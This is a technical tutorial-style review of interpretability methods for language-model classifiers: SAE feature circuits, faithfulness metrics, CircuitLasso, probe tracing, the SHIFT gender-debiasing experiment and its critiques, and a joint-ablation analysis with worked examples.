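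Changing the backward pass is a remedy that takes less computation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient computed using rules that hold some quantities constant, such as the attention weights and the factor by which a normalisation layer rescales each vector. They tested this on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model must supply the recipient's name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the new scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. This was the largest gain, and the gains for attention outputs were smaller. On Pythia-70M's feature circuits, RelP roughly matched integrated gradients without the ten steps. Its main drawback is that users must choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

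### Joining the features into a graph

Marks and colleagues substitute the SAE's features and error term $\varepsilon$ into the running model, and treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant when they compute feature gradients. Otherwise, since $\varepsilon$ is the original vector minus the reconstruction, raising a feature's activation would raise the reconstruction and lower $\varepsilon$ by the same amount, so every feature's gradient would be zero. Each error term also becomes a node with its own attribution score. A large score means that something the SAE has not turned into features affects the decision at that point.

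An edge needs a score of its own. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u' - u).$$

From right to left, the factors are the change in the upstream activation, its effect on the downstream activation, and the downstream activation's effect on the margin. Suppose the praise feature has an activation of 4, each unit of it adds 0.5 to the verdict feature, and each unit of the verdict feature adds 0.6 to the margin. For zero ablation, the edge score is 0.6 × 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −1.2. If the praise feature's total score is −2, the remaining −0.8 reaches the output without passing through the verdict feature.

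The formula works as it stands when nothing in the graph lies between the two nodes. But a feature in the residual stream after layer 3 can affect one after layer 4 directly, or through layer 4's attention and MLP features. Those indirect routes already have edges, so counting them again would inflate the direct edge. The correction subtracts them:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_h \frac{\partial d}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}\right)(u' - u),$$

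where $h$ runs over the nodes in between.

Marks and colleagues then prune the graph using two thresholds. They keep a node if the absolute value of its score exceeds $T_N$, and an edge if the absolute value of its score exceeds $T_E$. In several of their circuits, $T_N$ is 0.1 and $T_E$ is 0.01. Using absolute values keeps features that count against the output as well as those that support it. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and the researchers raised them for some tasks to get graphs small enough to read.

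Marks and colleagues also had to combine scores from many texts. If all the texts follow one template, a feature on the second word can have its own node, because the second word always plays the same role. Biographies and reviews don't share a template, so for these they add up a feature's scores over all tokens of a text before averaging over texts. Each feature then appears only once in the graph, which no longer shows where in the text it acted. An explanation of a single review can keep the positions.

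Their clearest example is verb agreement in sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". In the graph, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. One pathway promotes matching verbs in general. Another uses features that mark the boundaries of the relative clause, and attention carries the subject's number to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85 per cent of its features with this one, so Pythia-70M seems to process the two constructions similarly.

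### Faithfulness and completeness

A graph can look sensible and still omit most of what the model does. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact. Let $m(M)$ be the average margin of the full model, $m(C)$ the average margin when one ablates every node outside circuit $C$, and $m(\emptyset)$ the average margin when one ablates every node. Then

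$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} .$$

Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)} .$$

The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 for completeness, because nothing should remain once the circuit is gone.

For example, suppose a classifier's average margin is 4. Replacing all features with their means lowers the margin to 1, replacing only those outside the circuit lowers it to 3.4, and replacing only those inside lowers it to 1.3. Faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8 and completeness is (1.3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.1, which would be a good result.

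In the agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable when they annotated the graph for relative clauses, and the resulting 86-node graph had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A circuit small enough for people to read may therefore not be the one with high faithfulness.

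Completeness is often easier to achieve. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on these tasks, even with all the error terms left in place. This shows that those nodes are necessary, but they may be only a small part of the mechanism.

A more serious criticism is that both scores depend on the choice of ablation. Setting the features in the example to zero instead of their means might give a margin of −1 with every node ablated and 1.5 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness would then be (1.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.5. The classifier and the circuit are the same, but the features outside the circuit no longer supply their usual background support. The Gemma-2-2b experiment, in which the most important attention head changed with the baseline, suggests that such differences can be large in practice.

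With mean ablation, the choice of texts used to compute the means also matters. Marks and colleagues took the means from the task's own data, separately for each token position, so their fully ablated model still has information about the task but not about the particular sentence. If someone did this for sentiment using only positive reviews, the praise feature would stay at its typical level for positive reviews even in the "empty" circuit. The denominator would shrink, and the scores would do little to explain why the classifier calls these reviews positive.

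The choice of what to exempt from ablation also affects the result. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early features tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words. When they removed the residual stream's error terms, the highest faithfulness any feature circuit could reach fell severely, so much of the good score depends on components that nobody has interpreted.

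Faithfulness can also exceed 1. For example, a circuit for the film review that left out "complaint about pace" could have a larger margin than the full model. In an average over many reviews, scores above 1 can hide the circuit's failures on some of them. Both formulas depend only on which nodes are in the circuit, so two graphs with the same nodes but completely different arrows get identical scores.

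### Regressions between layers

CircuitLasso, the method of Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoids gradients and interventions altogether. It records feature activations on many texts and asks which features in one layer best predict each feature in the next. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the activations for an earlier and a later layer, with one column per text, the method finds the matrix

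$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises bad predictions, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient is an edge. A final regression links the last layer's features to the label. This gives one circuit for a whole dataset. For a single text, one can rank the last layer's features by the absolute value of their coefficient in the final regression multiplied by their activation on that text, and start from the highest-ranked features.

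Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small and the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), whose sentences linguists have marked as grammatical or not. They used 8,551 sentences and SAEs with 32,768 features in each of 12 layers, and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence. To label a feature, they looked at the words that activated it and changed those words. One feature had an activation of 1.35 on "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" and zero when they replaced "himself" with "him", so they labeled the feature "-self".

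The resulting circuit covers layers 8 to 12. Each layer has a "-self" feature linked to the one before, although the one in layer 11 responds only to "himself". Elsewhere, two features merge into one. The label depends partly on a "-self" feature, which makes sense because many ungrammatical examples misuse reflexive pronouns. It also depends on features for hunger, tiredness and final punctuation, which have no obvious bearing on grammar. Yin and colleagues chose these starting points and paths because people could interpret them, so this selection doesn't show how interpretable the whole circuit is.

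Some of its edges are hard to believe, such as one from a hunger feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and attribute it to sentences in which the two ideas occur together. In "He said that himself was hungry", for example, averaging over tokens puts both features into the same column of data, so the regression can use one to predict the other. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a feature on "hungry" cannot influence anything at the earlier word "himself".

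More generally, a regression edge does not establish causation. It shows that the earlier feature helps predict the later one, which also happens if something else activates both. If "superb" activated the praise and verdict features separately, the regression would still include an edge between them. The order of the layers determines the edge's direction but not whether it should exist. The regression also has the ambiguity that Guo and colleagues found in predictive scores when two features always have the same activation. Yin and colleagues accept much of this, describing the method as a linear stand-in for the network and warning against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects.

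The circuit also may not explain GPT-2's own decision, because the last regression predicts the linguists' labels rather than an output of GPT-2. A feature may be included because it helps this new classifier judge grammar, even if GPT-2 doesn't use it for that purpose. The classifier's accuracy on test sentences is 72.8 per cent, only modestly better than the roughly 69 per cent achieved by calling every sentence grammatical.

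The main test of the edges used InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known because their makers built them in. The nodes in this test were model components such as attention heads, not SAE features. Over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso's graphs had 3.16 wrong or missing edges on average, compared with 2.98 for a method based on integrated gradients and 3.61 for one based on simple gradients. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, while the other two took 49 and 34. Yin and colleagues describe this as equal accuracy with less computation, which is fair as a comparison between the methods. But the true circuits in the 16 synthetic tasks have only 3.3 edges on average, so a graph with no edges would average 3.3 errors. On those tasks, CircuitLasso averaged 2.3 errors and found 40 per cent of the true edges.

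On CoLA, Yin and colleagues also ablated features in GPT-2 itself. Their circuit was about as faithful and complete as one from Marks and colleagues' method, after they excluded error terms and the attention and MLP features from the latter. This supports their choice of nodes, but they tested edges only by setting coefficients to zero in the regression, which can show only what the regression relies on. Their method seems most useful for quickly proposing edges to test in the model.

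### Tracing a probe through transcoders

Gradients through an MLP are unreliable for large changes because the MLP is nonlinear. One way around this is to replace the MLP. A transcoder is a network that reads an MLP's input and approximates its output as a sum of a few feature directions:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b .$$

An SAE approximately reconstructs its input vector, so its features describe a state of the network rather than a step in the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed in one layer can contribute to the approximate MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore represent something the model detects early and keeps using, whereas separate SAEs would produce a new copy in every layer.

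With transcoders in place, one can also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the given text. Every path from one feature's output to the next feature's input is then linear, so the edge scores are exact for this frozen network. They are still approximations for the real model, whose attention may shift when a feature changes.

Researchers have mostly used such graphs to explain why a language model predicted a particular next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the score of a linear probe. For toxicity, the probe's direction is the average internal vector of toxic texts minus that of non-toxic texts, and the score measures how far a new text's vector points in this direction. With a cut-off, the probe becomes a two-label classifier on a frozen model. The classifier's margin is the score minus the cut-off,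 so a graph that traces the score explains the classifier's decision directly.

Probes were trained at every layer, and each concept was traced from the layer where the probe score rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity (90 per cent probe accuracy) and layer 21 for film-review sentiment (80 per cent). Each graph was then pruned, first to the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on the target, and then to the edges that carry 95 per cent of what remains.

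To check the graphs, they built a second graph for each text to explain the next token, then ablated the features found only in the original graph, only in the second, or in both. The table gives the results for toxicity.

| Features ablated | Toxicity score, Gemma-2-2B | Next token changed | Toxicity score, Llama-3.2-1B | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 0.43 | 0% |
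| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | −0.10 | 0% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 0.67 | 78% |

The features specific to the probe's graph clearly matter to its score. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the effect, because ablating the other graph's features changed the token every time but barely affected the score, though the two sets may differ in size and activity. The last row complicates the paper's claim that detecting a concept and producing output are separable. Many features serve both, and in Llama, ablating these shared features raised the toxicity score.

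Palit and colleagues then looked for features whose presence in a text's graph predicts the probe's margin. For toxicity, most of the signal came from two features in the first layer, one active on insults about a person's intelligence or sanity and the other on strong expletives and slurs. So the probe seems to depend heavily on individual words. Palit and colleagues had paired toxic sentences with polite paraphrases, hoping to rule out topic keywords and isolate the intent to harm. But such paraphrases mostly remove the offensive words, which may be why a detector of offensive words does so well.

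The results for sentiment were weaker. The most informative feature appeared in the graphs of 87 of 100 texts and activated almost equally on positive and negative ones, so it probably detects film reviews rather than approval. Another feature activates on positive superlatives, but also on the same words in proper names. A third responds to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and tends to indicate negative sentiment. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on the whole sentence, through negation or metaphor, and that a list of features captures only part of the sentiment.

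### What the edges add

These findings about toxicity and sentiment are all about features, and one could state them without mentioning the edges between features. David, who replicated Marks and colleagues' method on GPT-2 small, makes this complaint about such graphs in general. He finds the features suggestive but writes that the edges "don't really add to my understanding".

His evidence comes from five prompts. For each, he took the feature with the largest effect on the output and checked whether it promoted the model's top prediction. It did for two prompts, where the top predictions were the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and the word "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". He then followed the strongest edges back from these two features. Of the three upstream features he found for each, two had no clear meaning and one responded to casual exclamations. Two of the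 three were the same for both prompts, although the predictions are unrelated.

Five prompts is a small sample, and the choice of target may have made the results worse. David traced the model's overall loss on the next token rather than the margin between two candidate answers. A feature that helps with almost any prediction can score highly on the loss, whereas its support for both answers cancels in a margin. But his objection that an arrow from an upstream feature explains nothing to people who can't say what the feature means doesn't depend on these details.

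David argues that SAEs approximate the model separately at each point, and that explanatory circuits need features that span layers. He cites Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders, which he says revealed the full procedure its model Claude uses to add two-digit numbers. He may be right about arithmetic, where each step has a definite result. But Palit and colleagues also used cross-layer transcoders and still learned little from individual edges when studying sentiment.

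Statistics of the whole graph, such as the largest edge weight and how far influence is concentrated in a few nodes, predicted a probe's accuracy at a given layer with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the cross-validation could train on one layer and test on the next for the same concept, and graphs from neighbouring layers are often nearly identical. The correlation could be much lower for a new concept.

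One of the circuits that Marks and colleagues discovered automatically, for predicting the word "to", contains two largely separate routes. One starts from words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other from objects that come in between, as in "They asked us to". Both routes affect the output in the last layer without fully merging. The texts look like examples of a single behaviour, and a list of features would not reveal the two routes. Knowing about them helps predict the effects of interventions, because disabling one route should leave predictions for the other kind of sentence mostly intact.

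So an edge is informative when it implies a result that the list of features does not determine. In the film review, for example, the arrow from praise to verdict implies that ablating the praise feature will lower the margin less if one holds the verdict feature at its original activation.

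## A worked case: removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change how their classifier distinguishes biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. The classifier is a logistic regression on Pythia-70M, trained on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could label every training example correctly from gender alone. Their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), is meant to make the classifier rely on profession by removing the features that a person considers irrelevant to profession.

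### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues drew two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT may use labels only from the ambiguous set and is evaluated on the balanced set.

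The usual remedy for a classifier that relies on the wrong signal is to train it on examples where the signal and the label come apart, which here means female professors and male nurses. SHIFT is for situations where nobody has such examples, or where nobody knows what the wrong signal is. It has four steps:

1. Compute a circuit for the classifier's decisions on the ambiguous set, using gradients and a zero baseline.
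2. Inspect every feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the ambiguous set with the ablations in place. In this experiment, only the logistic regression changed and the language model stayed frozen.

The circuit for Pythia-70M had 67 features. The researchers interpreted each one using general text and its effect on the output tokens, then judged 55 irrelevant and kept 12. Much of the circuit detects gendered pronouns and names. One feature they removed is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née", while one they kept is active on "RN" and "nurse". They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, where the circuit had 46 features, and removed all but 3.

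### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set in per cent. "Gender" is the accuracy when the classifier's outputs are scored as predictions of gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
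| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

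The keyword classifier describes each biography by its similarity to 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and learns to predict the label from those 20 numbers. The methods in the two rows marked "chosen with labels" ablate as many units as SHIFT, but they select the units that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, using information that SHIFT doesn't have.

One can work out more from the profession and gender columns. Half the balanced set matches the training pattern and half conflicts with it. If $a$ is the profession accuracy on the matching half and $b$ on the conflicting half, then

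$$P = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2},$$

where $P$ is profession accuracy and $G$ is gender accuracy. This gives $a = P + G - 0.5$ and $b = P - G + 0.5$. The original Pythia classifier was therefore right on about 99 per cent of matching biographies and 25 per cent of conflicting ones. After SHIFT without retraining, the figures are about 93 and 85 per cent. The classifier's weights were the same in both cases, so they must already have responded to evidence about profession, which the evidence about gender had usually outweighed.

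The ablation reduced accuracy more in Gemma, where accuracy on matching biographies fell from almost 100 to about 78 per cent. Some of the 43 removed features may also have carried information about profession. Or the removed features may have favoured one label on average, so that setting them to zero moved every margin towards the other. Retraining could correct either problem, and it raised profession accuracy to 95.0 per cent.

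Retraining could also have undone the edit. Gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set, so a new classifier would probably have learned to use any strong gender signal that survived. Gender accuracy nevertheless stayed close to 50 per cent, which suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information a linear classifier could easily use. But the retrained classifier has new weights, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how the original one reached its decisions. The row without retraining is the relevant result for that question.

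Marks and colleagues say the retrained classifier performs as well as one trained on the balanced set. This is true of overall accuracy, but on Pythia its accuracy on the worst group is still about 3 points lower.

They also take the tie at 88.5 per cent between SHIFT and the features chosen with labels as evidence that their judgements of relevance were good. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both methods remove 55 of the same 67 features and so must have at least 43 in common. In Gemma, they must share at least 40 of the 43 features each removes. Removing 55 random features from the circuit would have tested the judgements better.

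The random ablations in the table removed features chosen from the SAEs' full set, and most of those features are inactive on most tokens. If the features were drawn evenly from all of Pythia's SAEs, on average only one of the 55 would be active on about one token in six. Removing them was therefore unlikely to change anything.

The comparison with neurons is more convincing. The researchers gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret essentially none of the neurons. Choosing neurons using labels didn't solve the problem either, because the neurons most involved in detecting gender were also useful for detecting profession.

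One objection to SHIFT is that the general text used to interpret the features probably contains some examples of female professors or male nurses, which the method is claimed not to need. In response, one of SHIFT's researchers predicted that the features would be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. That seems likely for this task, because gender and profession appear in different words. Someone can see that a feature is active on "she" and not on "nurse" even if the two words always occur together. Two properties would be harder to tell apart if both depended on the whole text.

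### Do a few words account for the result?

A critic who later re-examined the Pythia experiment found that individual words were enough to explain most of SHIFT's success. Ten of the 55 removed features belong to the SAE directly after the embedding, the step that looks up a vector for each token. Attention has not yet moved information between tokens at that point, so these features can respond only to a token's identity. The critic ablated the ten embedding features and the other 45 separately, without retraining. The critic also deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text.

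| Intervention on Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| Words deleted, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Words deleted, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5 | not given |

Deleting gendered words and classifying from layer 1 does as well as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, SHIFT with retraining is better, at 93.1 per cent against 86.5 for word deletion. Someone who only wants a fair classifier can choose any layer, so the comparison at layer 1 is reasonable. For another language model, the critic deleted the gendered words and trained a classifier on the averaged embeddings, before any layer of the network had processed the text. This classifier reached 92.7 per cent.

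The critic objected to the task, not to SHIFT itself. A dictionary containing only detectors for particular words could still do well on these biographies, so a good result doesn't show that SAEs can separate more abstract concepts. The critic suggested harder tests, such as improving a probe that detects deception or finding irrelevant features in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

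A reply accepted that the simpler method matches SHIFT, but distinguished testing whether SHIFT works as intended from testing whether it is better than simpler methods. SHIFT could have failed the first test if, for example, the ablations had left enough information for the classifier to learn gender again, but it did not fail in that way. On this task, it is no better than simpler methods.

The reply questioned whether SHIFT would keep working on harder tasks where word deletion fails, since SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, the two methods might fail on the same tasks. The 84 per cent accuracy from ablating only the later features is slight evidence against this, but those features may still depend on the same words. The reply called the evidence for SHIFT's wider usefulness very weak and suggested comparing the methods on other tasks.

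SHIFT has one advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. Deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete, whereas someone who finds a circuit full of pronoun detectors could discover a problem they had not suspected. The experiment doesn't test this because the researchers built the correlation with gender into the data themselves.

### From experiment to benchmark

Other researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with either a language model or a second probe. The version with a probe trains it to predict gender, ranks the SAE's features by their contribution to its output, and ablates the top $N$ in the biased profession classifier. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard collection of SAE tests, adopted the procedure under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR) and applies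 it to Bias in Bios and to a set of Amazon product reviews. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the ablation closes the whole gap.

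By this formula, the original Pythia experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The ten embedding features alone would score about 0.76, so features that only recognise words can score highly on this task.

The benchmark also tests something different from the original experiment. It measures whether an SAE has separate features for gender and profession, so that removing the first leaves the second intact. This is a reasonable property to want in an SAE. But SHIFT was supposed to work without gender labels, and the probe that selects features for the benchmark needs them. The benchmark also involves no circuit, and nobody has to understand the features. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the measure to combinations of several SAEs, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) includes it among its measures of SAE quality.

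The score may not measure even this reliably. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma-2-2b SAE, changing only the random seed. With 500 features ablated, the mean SCR score was 0.35, and two single runs would have to differ by about 0.09 for us to be confident that the difference was real. With 10 features ablated, the mean was 0.17 and the required difference was 0.03.

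Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. With 500 features ablated, SCR scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 10 features ablated, they fell for two of the four. On artificial data with known true features, scores for large $N$ were negatively correlated with how well the SAE had recovered those features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs. Good SCR scores therefore add little support to the original experiment, but these results don't affect the experiment itself, in which people selected the features and a large change in accuracy followed.

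The results of the human version of SHIFT can also depend on the dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated it with specialised SAEs, which raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent before retraining but made a difference of only half a point after retraining.

### What the edit reveals about the circuit

The edit is good evidence that the removed features, as a group, influenced the classifier's decisions. It also gives some support to their labels. For example, if the 55 features had detected sentence length, removing them would not have reduced gender accuracy from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent while raising profession accuracy. But the edit does not confirm the role or label of each feature. Ten features produced most of the improvement, so a few mislabelled or unimportant ones among the other 45 could easily have gone unnoticed.

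The result is less informative about the 12 features left in place. The edited classifier still identifies most professions, but the evidence it uses could come from the circuit's features for nursing and academia, from the many features whose scores were too low for the circuit, or from the SAEs' error terms. SHIFT leaves all of these untouched. Testing the 12 features' role would require ablating them as well and checking whether profession accuracy fell towards 50 per cent. In Gemma, only 3 features from the circuit remained, and they seem unlikely to account for the retrained classifier's 95.0 per cent accuracy.

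The edit does not use the graph's edges. A person judges the features individually in the second step and ablates them in the third. If all the edges had been deleted or redrawn at random, the same 55 features would have been removed and the accuracies would have been identical.

Yin and colleagues come close to showing that the edges are unnecessary. They ranked the features of a single layer by how well they predicted profession in a sparse regression, removed those that looked related to gender, and used no connections between layers. On Pythia, profession accuracy was 90.5 per cent, and 94.2 after retraining. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 81.5 and 96.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 and 96.0 for SHIFT. Finding candidate features on Pythia took 37 seconds instead of 258, not counting the time people spent interpreting them. They attribute the slightly better accuracy to more precise feature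 editing, and explicitly not to circuit learning.

The original accuracy in the re-examination was 61.9 per cent. Removing the embedding features alone raised it by about 24 points, and removing the later features alone raised it by about 22, but removing both raised it by only 27. One explanation is that edges carry gender information from the embedding features to the later gender features, so removing either group blocks the same signal.

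However, two independent signals can produce the same pattern. Suppose that, for a male nurse, one group of features adds 3 to the margin for "professor", the other group adds another 3, and evidence about his job subtracts 4. The margin is 2, so the classifier wrongly labels him a professor. Removing either group lowers the margin to −1 and corrects the label. Removing both lowers it to −4, but accuracy doesn't improve further because the label was already correct. These accuracies fit a graph with no edge between the groups as well as they fit a graph with one. To tell the two graphs apart, one could ablate the embedding features and measure whether the later gender features become less active.

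## Upstream, downstream and joint ablation

If ablating the embedding features weakens the later gender features, there is an edge between the two groups. This edge may carry only a small part of the embedding features' effect on the margin, because they may also affect the output by other routes. To find out how much it carries, one can ablate the earlier features (the upstream set, $U$), the later features (the downstream set, $D$) and both at once, and compare the margin drops.

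The design combines tests that researchers already use separately. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) compared joint with single ablations of neurons in a small digit classifier. Holding a later variable fixed while changing an earlier one comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. No published study of a text classifier seems to have run the upstream, downstream and joint ablations on the same sets of SAE features, so the evidence comes from experiments that used part of the design.

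### The drops and their interaction

Let $m$ be the original margin, and let $m_U$, $m_D$ and $m_{UD}$ be the margins after ablating the upstream set, the downstream set and both. The three drops are

$$D_U = m - m_U, \qquad D_D = m - m_D, \qquad D_{UD} = m - m_{UD},$$

and the interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate ones:

$$I = D_{UD} - D_U - D_D .$$

In the film review example, now with invented numbers, the praise feature has activation $u = 1$ and the contrast feature has activation $w = 1$. Together they activate the verdict feature, $d = 2u + w = 3$. The margin is $d + 0.5u = 3.5$, where the $0.5u$ term is a small additional effect of praise that bypasses the verdict feature.

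| Run | $u$ | $d$ | Margin | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | – |
| Ablate $u$ | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Ablate $d$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Ablate $u$, hold $d$ at 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The interaction is 3.5 − 2.5 − 3.0 = −2.0. The praise feature gives the label 2.0 of support through the verdict feature. Ablating either feature removes this support, so the separate drops count it twice and the interaction is negative.

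The last row shows the restoration test. Holding the verdict feature at its original activation reduces the effect of removing praise from 2.5 to 0.5, so 2.0 of the 2.5 (80 per cent) passed through the verdict feature.

In the joint run, the downstream ablation has to subtract the activation $d$ has at that point, which is 1, not its original activation of 3. Subtracting the stored original value would push $d$ to −2 and the margin to −2. The joint drop would then be 5.5, the sum of the separate drops, so the measured interaction would be zero. This mistake makes the features of any linear circuit appear to act independently.

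To run the restoration test with an SAE, one ablates $U$, runs the model up to the downstream layer and encodes the new vector. One then restores the features in $D$ to their original activations and leaves all other features and the error term as the upstream ablation left them. The remaining drop includes the effects of every route that avoids $D$, including those through the error term and features outside the circuit, so it doesn't show that $U$ acts on the output directly.

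### What different arrangements predict

If the sets lie in series, so that $U$ affects the margin only through $D$, ablating $U$ changes nothing once $D$ is at its baseline, so $D_{UD} = D_D$ and $I = -D_U$. If the sets act in parallel, with neither affecting the other and their contributions adding up, $D_{UD} = D_U + D_D$ and $I = 0$. If each set can make up for the loss of the other, the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops and $I$ is positive.

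Two quite different arrangements can produce the same three drops, so these predictions can't be reversed to infer the arrangement from the drops. In each of the five small circuits in the table, $u$ has an activation of 2. The column $D_R$ gives the drop in the restoration test.

| Arrangement | Rule | $D_U$ | $D_D$ | $D_{UD}$ | $I$ | $D_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | $d = u$, margin $= d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
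| Both needed | $d = 2$, margin $= \min(u, d)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Parallel | $d = 2$, margin $= u + d$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Recruited backup | $d = \max(0, 2 - u)$, margin $= u + d$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Either is enough | $d = 2$, margin $= \max(u, d)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |

In the "both needed" circuit, $u$ and $d$ don't affect each other, but some later step requires both. Its three drops are identical to those of the series circuit, so a negative interaction alone can't justify drawing an arrow from $u$ to $d$. Restoration distinguishes the two circuits because holding $d$ in place restores the margin only in the series circuit. The two circuits with a positive interaction also differ in whether $u$ affects $d$. In one, $d$ is inactive until $u$ is removed, while in the other $d$ is active all along and the classifier doesn't need both.

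One can use the restoration drop to split the interaction into two parts:

$$I = -(D_U - D_R) + N, \qquad N = (D_{UD} - D_D) - D_R .$$

The difference $D_U - D_R$ is the part of the upstream effect that passes through $D$. It is negative for a recruited backup, which reduces the damage from removing $U$. $N$ compares the effect of removing $U$ when $D$ is at its baseline with the effect when $D$ is at its original activation. If $N$ is zero, as it is in the film review, the interaction measures only mediation.

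The two parts can also cancel. If 1 logit of the upstream effect passes through $D$ and $N$ is also 1, then $I = 0$, and the sets look parallel even though an edge connects them. Averaging over texts can cause the same cancellation, because the sets may lie in series on some texts and back each other up on others.

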